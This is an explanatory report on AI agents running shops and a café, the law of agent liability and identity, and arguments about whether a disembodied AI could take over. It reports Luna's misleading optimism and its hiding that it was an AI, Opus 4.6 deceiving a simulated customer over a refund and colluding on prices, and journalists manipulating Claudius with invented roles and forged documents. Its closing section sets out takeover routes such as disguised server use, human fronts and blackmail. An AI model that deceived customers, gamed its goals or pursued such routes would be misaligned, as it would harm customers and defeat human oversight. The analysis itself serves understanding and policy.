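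The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes moving the agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and giving it software for tracking customers, a display of what it had paid for each item, and a way to charge customers before ordering. One of the most effective changes was simply requiring Claudius to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

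A second agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Neither saw a problem with a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire the person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

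In the second phase, people still did all the physical work. They also had to approve purchases, because Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, and they helped the agents get out of awkward deals with customers.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun, but journalists at The Wall Street Journal did more damage. In November 2025 the newspaper accepted a vending machine run by Claudius for its office. The machine had no sensors or locks, so the columnist Joanna Stern stocked it and recorded its contents herself.

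The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them sent more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a company rule he had invented and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

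The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had a CEO agent called Seymour Cash, and for a while it rejected such requests. The journalist who had invented the Soviet story then forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to these, the board had suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents eventually accepted the documents as real, and everything was free again.

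The newsroom was an unusually hostile test, since most customers don't spend hours trying to ruin a shop. But a business that deals with the public can't choose who writes to it, and one determined person was enough. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history might have made the agent lose track of its original instructions. The forgery worked because Claudius had no way to check who was on the board, whereas a human manager would probably have phoned someone.

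### Who did what at Andon Market?

Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened on a fashionable street in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Its instructions were to open a shop and make a profit.

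Headlines described a shop run entirely by AI. In practice, people did a good deal of the work:

| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand, found painters and commissioned a mural | Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits; contractors did the painting |
| Money | Decided how to spend it | Andon Labs provided it |
| Stock | Chose, ordered and priced the goods | Staff put them on the shelves |
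| Staff | Advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants, chose whom to hire and planned shifts | Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay |
| Daily running | Dealt with suppliers, told customers the prices and processed sales | Staff opened the shop, greeted customers and watched for theft |

Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna found the painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry. The workers Luna hired earned $22 to $24 an hour without health benefits. Felix Johnson, the store lead, told The New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted, that Luna checked in often over Slack and had a kind tone, but that its choice of stock was "very all over the place."

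The AI agent Luna turned an empty unit into a working shop mainly by messaging strangers, which is a substantial achievement for software. But Andon Labs supplied the legal standing and money that Luna lacked. The lease alone committed the company to $270,000 in rent over three years.

### Luna as a manager

Luna, the AI agent running the shop, failed to schedule any staff around the opening, according to SFist (2026). Two weeks later, another scheduling mistake had closed the shop for three days. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Some of the shop's smiley-face shirts and mugs came back from the printer with only a circle. Luna also kept ordering candles when they already filled the shelves.

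Luna also withheld information and was too optimistic. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna once chose not to disclose that it was an AI. Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). On day 13 it published a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. At about the same time, The Star put the shop's losses at $13,000. Both could be true, since revenue can grow while a business loses money, but anyone who relied on Luna's account would have been misled about how the shop was doing.

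Customers had less success getting free goods from Luna than the journalists had with Claudius. PYMNTS reports that Luna gave a free sweatshirt to someone who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop, but refused a candle to a television reporter who tried the same thing.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action until someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna first proposed a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager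 just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Other details suggest that Luna had limited authority over the shop floor. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same employee asking to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, Luna told the employee to "STOP" leaving the shop because nobody else was there. A human manager could have intervened in person. Luna then rushed to find a replacement and recommended a candidate who had doubtful qualifications and had already missed an interview.

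The staff who stayed had learned to ignore some instructions from Luna, the AI manager. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum that "It's almost like I'm running the store" while the AI keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because going would have left the shop floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager," mainly because it was flexible when people needed time off.

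### How much money did the shop lose?

The $13,000 loss that The Star reported for Luna is easy to misread. Good Morning America reported in April that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods. The loss is exactly the difference between those two amounts, so it apparently excludes rent and wages. It also includes the full cost of stock that hadn't sold yet.

When an SFGate reporter visited in September, screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. That balance probably doesn't reflect all the costs, since five months' rent alone would be $37,500. SFGate also reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the model, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes.

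The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of Olipop soda, he had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for it. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Johnson was standing at the counter but wasn't allowed to sell him the drink.

Some of the loss came from Andon Labs' own choices. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, which must have reduced sales. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the project "part store and part social experiment," and Andon Labs describes the shop as a way to document what goes wrong, not as a commercial venture. But the shop also got free publicity from the national press, which few new gift shops do. Nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same budget, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss was Luna's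 fault.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Baristas made the coffee and Mona did almost everything else. To hire a barista, it posted the job, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made an offer, according to Fortune (2026).

Nextgov/FCW (2026) put the café's sales for the first two weeks at about $4,700. By the time of a May report from AP (2026), the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. It had spent more than $16,000 in a few weeks. Daily Sabah reports that much of this went on one-time setup costs, which any new café would have.

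Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. If the average customer spends $10, that is less than $100 a day, down from about $335 a day in the first two weeks. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, not counting coffee, rent or baristas. Many of the first customers probably came out of curiosity about the AI and didn't become regulars.

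### Why an agent buys the same things again

Mona bought 6,000 napkins, its most famous purchase, as well as 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a small café. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf. Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread. On other days it missed the bakery's deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

In Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*, a technical employee blamed Mona's memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. An agent that works for weeks produces much more text than fits, so its software must drop or summarise the older parts. When the record of an order disappears, the model has no information that it placed one.

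Suppose napkins take ten days to arrive and Mona's records go back only five. On day 1, napkins are running low, so Mona orders some. On day 6, the stock is even lower and Mona can see no record of the first order, so it reasonably places another. An operator could prevent the duplicate order by keeping a list of open orders in a database and making the agent check it before buying. Claudius became more reliable after Anthropic gave it similar tools and procedures. The same lack of older records could also explain Luna's missing attendance policy.

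Mona made some bad purchases because it didn't understand what the kitchen could do or what belongs in a sandwich, not because it had forgotten an order. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

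In the earlier *Vending-Bench* study, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine for long periods. Every model had some runs that collapsed, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery dates. But the collapses didn't tend to happen when the context window filled up, so the researchers doubted that memory limits had caused them.

### How small errors add up

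Like a job split among many hired workers, a long task can fail even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which have to work, and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the agent fails four times out of ten. Now suppose it can try each step a second time. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing all ten steps becomes

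0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

One retry therefore cuts the failure rate from 40% to 2.5%. This figure assumes that the agent notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the failure rate is about 23%. If it notices them all but half of the second attempts fail because the original cause is still there, the rate is about 22%.

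Neither assumption held in the shops. Luna didn't notice for months that it had stopped following its own policy. It kept reporting the same electrical cover as a coaster, so looking again didn't correct the mistake. Seymour Cash was supposed to catch Claudius's mistakes, but it shared too many of Claudius's weaknesses to be an independent check. People were better checks. The baristas knew about the eggs, an Anthropic employee knew about the onion law, and Andon Labs knew there was a handbook.

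Running a shop also takes far more than ten steps, and even with the retries in the example, an agent would get through 100 steps without a failure only about 78% of the time. It helps Luna and Mona that most of these steps don't depend on all the others. A café can still sell coffee with 6,000 napkins in the back room, although it can't open if nobody has a shift. A failure would do much more damage in a plan where each step needs the one before it.

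### Do newer models do better?

AI agents have clearly improved in simulations. Vending-Bench 2, a later version of Andon Labs' test, gives each model $500 and a simulated year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800 on average, Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000. Part of the improvement came from dishonesty. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, and tried to agree on prices with its competitors. According to Barmann, Petersson has said that developers are training models to be more "ruthless" in following goals.

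Good results in a simulation don't guarantee a profitable shop. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its rivals in a competitive version of Vending-Bench by investing heavily for ten simulated months and then concentrating on profit. The same model has lost money at Andon Market. Customers of a simulated vending machine buy according to a formula, and nobody has to persuade them to come in from the street. Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna "can do all of those tasks individually," but that something more strategic might be missing.

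The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as design and video work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

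That is roughly a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, so results from a shop run by Sonnet 4.6 probably understate what current agents can do. But the projects start and end with files, so they don't test whether an agent can notice that a kitchen has no stove or get an employee to arrive on time. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half of the projects.

### What does losing money show?

Luna and Mona lost money, but many shops with human owners also fail to make a profit. The two agents still got painters, stock, a working shop and café, and employees who turned up on most days. An operator who wanted a warehouse or workshop for some other reason might not care whether it made a profit. For that operator, the main lesson of these trials is that an agent can already do much of the organising if someone else signs the lease and pays the bills.

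The losses matter much more for an AI system that has to support itself. At Andon Market, rent is $7,500 a month, and one worker at $22 an hour for eight hours a day costs about $5,300. If half the price of Luna's $28 mugs were profit, the shop would have to sell around 30 a day to cover these two costs, with nothing left over to pay for running the model. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

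A self-supporting agent might do better with an online business, which needs no shop or clerk. Gains on the Remote Labor Index make this more plausible than it was a year ago, but the agent would also need a way to get paid. For now, agents mostly run businesses on other people's money, and more people may soon be able to fund them. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its own system that lets anyone on a waiting list hand a business over to agents with email, a phone, a browser and access to a bank account.

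## Who is responsible for what an agent orders, and who can stop it?

Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and formally employed the staff because Luna, as software, could do neither. Only legal persons, which are human beings and certain organisations such as companies, can make contracts, employ people or be punished. When an AI agent places an order or hires a worker, a court therefore has to decide which person or organisation is responsible. This is usually easy for an ordinary purchase, but much harder when the agent pays a stranger to do something its operator never asked for.

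### Who pays for 202 boxes of dog food?

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, like a lawyer who acts for a client. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent must agree to act for someone else and under that person's control, and software can't agree to anything. A client can also sue a human agent who ignores instructions, but an AI agent can't legally own money to pay damages.

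US law treats the software as its user's tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The contract generally binds whoever used the program, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

The guide gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. The user may have to pay for all 202 boxes. The Act's rules on errors might not help, and the outcome can depend on whether the parties had agreed on a way to catch mistakes, such as a confirmation step. Developers often disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, which leaves the user with the bill unless a court refuses to enforce those terms.

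In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracts that attributes a system's actions to the person using it, even when the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, the seller can't rely on an order if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. This exception might cover an order for 202 boxes from a small flat. It probably wouldn't cover a £250 pair of shoes, even if the user had set a limit of $100, because the shop never saw the limit. The model law has no effect in a country until that country enacts it.

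Lawyers disagree about whether AI agents need new laws. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that existing English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Freshfields. The taskforce's statement isn't binding and covers only harm that nobody intended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts are too slow to trace responsibility among large numbers of agents working across several companies, and that governments should set up a register of agents.

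### When an agent hires people for a crime

Criminal law is harder to apply than contract law, because most serious crimes require a person who intended the act, knew about it or took a reckless risk. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines what would happen if an AI agent planned a crime and hired people to carry out parts of it. The paper covers five scenarios, mainly under UK law:

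- The operator has a lawful aim, but the agent commits a crime to achieve it.
- The operator orders a crime.
- Nobody can identify the operator.
- Several operators instruct one agent.
- Several agents instruct one another.

For each scenario, Krook asks whether the operator, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. Krook finds clear liability in only one, for the operator who orders the crime, and no liability in nine. The other ten depend on facts such as what a worker knew.

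These figures overstate the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario. Another is the unidentified operator, who may well be guilty but whom the police can't find. The gap that remains is in the first scenario, where the operator had a lawful aim, the developer didn't foresee the crime and the workers didn't know about it.

An old legal doctrine covers people who use others to commit crimes without their knowledge. In the English case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent. By the same reasoning, an operator who orders a crime would be guilty even if the worker who carried it out knew nothing of its purpose, and it shouldn't matter that software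 wrote the instructions. But the doctrine requires a guilty person giving the orders, so it can't fill the gap in the first scenario.

A worker becomes an accomplice only if they know the essential facts of the crime. Krook adds that a worker who suspects the truth and chooses not to ask may also be guilty.

Krook probably overstates how easily a court could convict an operator whose agent goes further than planned. The paper relies on a 1985 case in which it was enough for an accomplice to foresee that a further crime was possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in Jogee (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

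Negligence could fill some of the gap, since it requires carelessness instead of intent. Krook doubts that operators can foresee what an agent will do over hundreds of decisions, but expects this to change as the risks become common knowledge. Blycha and colleagues argue that it already has, because only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this a known risk. Their argument is stronger for an operator who gives an agent a bank account and leaves the agent unsupervised for a month than for someone who uses a shopping assistant once.

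Companies can't easily blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The case may help settle what courts expect of developers.

### A bench taken by mistake

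An invented case in England shows how these rules fit together. Nora asks her agent to furnish a community garden for less than £100. The agent finds a photograph of a café's bench on a pavement, wrongly concludes that someone is giving the bench away, and pays Sam £30 to bring it to the garden.

Nobody is guilty of theft, because theft requires dishonesty and neither Nora nor Sam was dishonest. Krook's paper describes such situations as crimes for which no one is responsible, but there was no crime here. The café can still bring a civil claim for the bench or its value against Nora, and probably against Sam too, since an honest mistake is generally no defence to taking someone else's property.

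Changing a few facts changes the result. If Nora knew who owned the bench and had the AI agent arrange for someone to collect it anyway, she is guilty of theft and Sam is, in legal terms, an innocent agent. If she finds out afterwards and keeps it, that may also be theft. If the café's name was on the bench and Sam suspected the truth but didn't ask, Sam may be guilty. If Nora hired Sam under a false name and never collected the bench, Sam is the only person the police can find.

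A civil claim works well for a bench, but it would be little use after a disaster if the operator couldn't afford the damages. Krook therefore proposes holding operators and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent or carelessness, when the risk is common knowledge. One model is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. Krook also suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

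Strict liability for operators would encourage them to supervise their agents and buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn, however, that it could discourage people from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage the risk. Strict liability is much harder to justify for workers, who usually know the least about the plan.

### Who can refuse or trace a request?

Several people and companies handle a request before it has a physical effect. Each can refuse it, and each keeps some record of it.

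| Who | How they can stop it | What they can trace | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to refuse, or close the account | The conversation, the tool calls and the account holder | An open model on the operator's own computer |
| Payment firm | Decline the payment or freeze the account | Who paid whom, how much and when | A purchase that looks normal, or some cryptocurrency payments |
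| Platform | Remove the listing or ban the account | Messages, and other jobs from the same account | Jobs spread over several accounts or platforms |
| Supplier | Reject the order or ask what it is for | The order and the delivery address | Common goods with many uses |
| Worker | Decline, ask questions or tell the police | The instructions, and what they saw on site | A believable false explanation |

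The model provider can often see more of an agent's plan than anyone else, because the whole plan may pass through its model. But it may notice a harmful plan too late. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had got around Claude's safeguards and used it to attack about 30 targets, a few successfully, before the company identified the hackers.

The worker sees the least of the plan but can notice things nobody else can. In Nora's case, the payment firm would see an ordinary £30 payment to someone with a van. Only Sam could see the café's name on the bench.

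Refusals also have drawbacks. A bank that blocks every unusual payment will block some from customers who are travelling, and a platform that asks for the purpose of each job learns a lot about its customers. Many of the records are useful only if investigators can connect them, for example by matching the account that posted a job to the card that paid for it.

### Would it help to give agents identities?

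The least intrusive proposal is for agents to sign their web requests, as ChatGPT Agent does. The company behind the agent signs each request with a private key, and websites check the signature against a public key the company publishes. A signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser and that any program can copy.

Signatures would catch impostors pretending to be a well-known agent, but not an agent that never signs and looks like an ordinary browser. They also identify the company but not its customer, which is good for privacy but means an investigator still has to ask the company for the customer's name. If websites rejected all unsigned automated traffic, small developers and people who run their own agents could lose access.

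Other proposals give each agent an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting other parties look up information about the particular copy of an AI system they are dealing with. Krook also discusses a plan by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to connect every agent to a human with a unique ID. All of one person's agents would belong to an "A-corp", which could make contracts, hold money and pay fines. The register that Blycha and colleagues propose would link each agent to a legal person and let someone withdraw the agent's authority.

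This would help a victim find someone to sue, and let a platform ban all of an operator's agents at once. Krook points out that punishing an identifier does little if the operator can create another. Verifying the operator's identity would make this harder, but criminals could use stolen identities or pay someone else to register, as they already do with bank accounts. Unregistered agents could still deal with any business that didn't check for registration.

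An identifier used everywhere would harm privacy much more than signatures would, because it could connect a person's shopping, medical questions and political donations. The system could replace the person's name with a number that only a court could link back to it, much like a car's number plate. But networks of cameras now use number plates to record people's movements, and websites could use agent numbers to track people in the same way.

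The third option is to keep logs. Unlike a signature or identifier, a record of the operator's instructions and the agent's tool calls could show whether Nora asked for the café's bench or the agent made a mistake. But logs rarely prevent harm, and an operator who runs an agent at home can delete or edit them. They also contain very private material. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, although those users had no part in the dispute.

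A signed request and a valid payment are probably enough when an agent orders a photograph of a bakery. The case for verifying the operator is stronger when an agent opens a bank account or orders synthetic DNA.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Websites can block agents that identify themselves. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, tests whether a website may exclude an agent that its customer has chosen. Before Perplexity released Comet, its AI browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

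Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). An appeals court paused the order within days and overturned it on August 4.

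The outcome of the appeal depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers.

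Both companies have a reasonable case. Amazon complained that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for someone, and shops have good reasons to want to know whether they are dealing with software. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. Two civil liberties groups, the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that Amazon's interpretation could also discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information (Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026)).

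On September 10 the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its August ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ruling only removed the temporary order and sent the dispute back to the trial court, so the case continues.

Amazon can still block agents technically and forbid them in its terms of service. An earlier case suggests that such terms can be effective. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ ended up with a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban. But enforcing Amazon's terms could mean acting against its own customers, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves those customers. Closing a customer's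 account would be simpler than suing, but Amazon would lose that customer.

### Software as a boss

When an AI agent manages staff, the legal employer is still a person or a company, so Andon Labs would probably have been responsible for any discrimination in Luna's hiring. The maker of the software may be responsible too. In 2024 a US court allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. Someone who takes a single job from an online marketplace has less protection, because they usually count as an independent contractor with no right to a minimum wage.

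Lawmakers have mostly regulated software that helps manage people, not AI agents specifically. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and has banned uses that result in discrimination. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

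The European Union has gone further for people who work through apps, such as couriers. Its Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Supporters of these rules argue that workers need someone who can hear their explanation and correct a mistake before they lose their income. Opponents argue that human review is slow and expensive, and that human managers can be biased too. Krook also warns that supervisors can grow dependent on an AI system and stop questioning it, so a reviewer needs enough time and information to disagree.

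The European rule may also fail to cover some AI agents that hire people, because it applies to the platforms that organise the work, not to their customers. An agent that found a worker through a simple listing site could end the arrangement by no longer replying.

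## Could an AI without robots gain control over people and infrastructure?

An AI agent can already order goods, hire strangers and operate some machines. Researchers and commentators disagree about what would happen if a much more capable AI system tried to use all of these channels to gain power. Some think the lack of robots would hardly slow it down. Others think that power depends on workers, buildings and supplies, and that an AI system would have great trouble getting and keeping them.

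The dispute is about what such a system could do. Most of the arguments assume, as a separate matter, that it would try to gain control.

### Early versions of the argument

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing whether an AI that could communicate only by text could persuade a person to release it from confinement. In his "AI-box" experiments, he played the AI, and a volunteer played a guard who intended to keep it confined. Yudkowsky reported that three of five guards let him out. He never published the conversations, and the volunteers knew it was a game, so this is weak evidence about real guards.

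The 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* sketches how an AI with only an internet connection might get physical tools. The AI would design biological molecules, order them from laboratories that serve online customers, and get one person to combine them into a tiny machine that could build better ones. This works only if such machines are possible, the AI can design them with very few failed attempts, and neither the suppliers nor the helper interferes.

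The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his May 2023 article for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee complained that the book spends less than three pages on how a takeover might work. The book mentions self-replicating technology that spreads before people notice, and an engineered virus. Bostrom warned readers not to dwell on such details, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could.

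Bostrom's warning is reasonable as a point about prediction. A beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But the warning makes the argument hard to test, since a defender can answer any flaw found in one plan by saying that a superintelligence would choose another.

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, Lee says he thinks chess is a misleading comparison for an AI takeover. Chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, while an AI system trying to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies and would lack much of the information it needed. Skill can make up for some material disadvantage, since chess programs can now beat many strong players even after giving up a knight, but nobody knows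 how large a disadvantage it could overcome outside a game.

### Karnofsky's people on another planet

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could threaten civilisation without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AI systems without bodies.

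An AI could run as many copies at once because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training a model takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years. Once training ends, the same computers can run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky estimated that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could have several hundred million copies, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

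His argument depends on these premises:

1. Each copy can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer.
2. Enough computing power is available to run a population comparable to humanity's.
3. The copies share a goal that conflicts with human interests, and they cooperate.
4. They can get some property and servers that people won't shut down.
5. From there, they can acquire enough equipment and influence to overpower everyone else.

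The analogy illustrates the first two premises well but understates the difficulty of the fourth. People on another planet would have their own food and power stations, while AI systems run on machines that humans own, supply with electricity and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but suggests that human allies could rent land and servers in their own names, so that an "AI headquarters" would legally belong to people. Alternatively, the copies could make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work while using them for something else.

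Once the headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. It could reach that point before anyone understood how serious the threat was.

### Hands that belong to other people

On their If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and suggest that a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory might be enough help for a superintelligence.

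Crime bosses who run their organisations from prison show that someone can direct serious physical activity through messages alone. But they normally built those organisations before they were imprisoned, so their followers already knew them and had seen what happened to people who disobeyed. An AI system starting from nothing would have to build that reputation remotely. It could more easily get help from people who needed only money or a believable explanation, which is why the number of helpers is so important to the argument.

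Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the best possible counterargument to his fears about AI takeover is that AI lacks a body. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds the kind of system he is worried about. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

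He gives three replies to the counterargument. The AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars. It could also speed up robotics research or build its own robots. Finally, it might not need a physical presence at all, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

The last reply is the strongest for the near future. Most employees of a large company never meet its owners but still build its warehouses and drive its lorries. However, they work for a legal entity that must pay them and that they can sue. An AI system would need a person or company to provide that entity, and whoever legally controlled the entity could turn against the system. The reply about self-driving cars is weaker because a car can move people and block roads but can't repair a transformer.

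Amodei expects AI systems to have varied and sometimes strange motives, and argues that this is dangerous even though he doesn't think they will inevitably seek power.

### Lee's case that power needs people and tools

Lee accepts that AI may eventually outperform people at almost all mental work, but he doubts that this would give it control of the physical world. His best example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible, but he couldn't build one on his own. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bombs.

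The example shows that an idea for a weapon is a small part of having one, and that whoever supplies the workers and factories usually keeps control of the result. But Szilard was trying to help his government, not to keep the bomb for himself, so his case can't show what a scientist determined to keep control might have managed.

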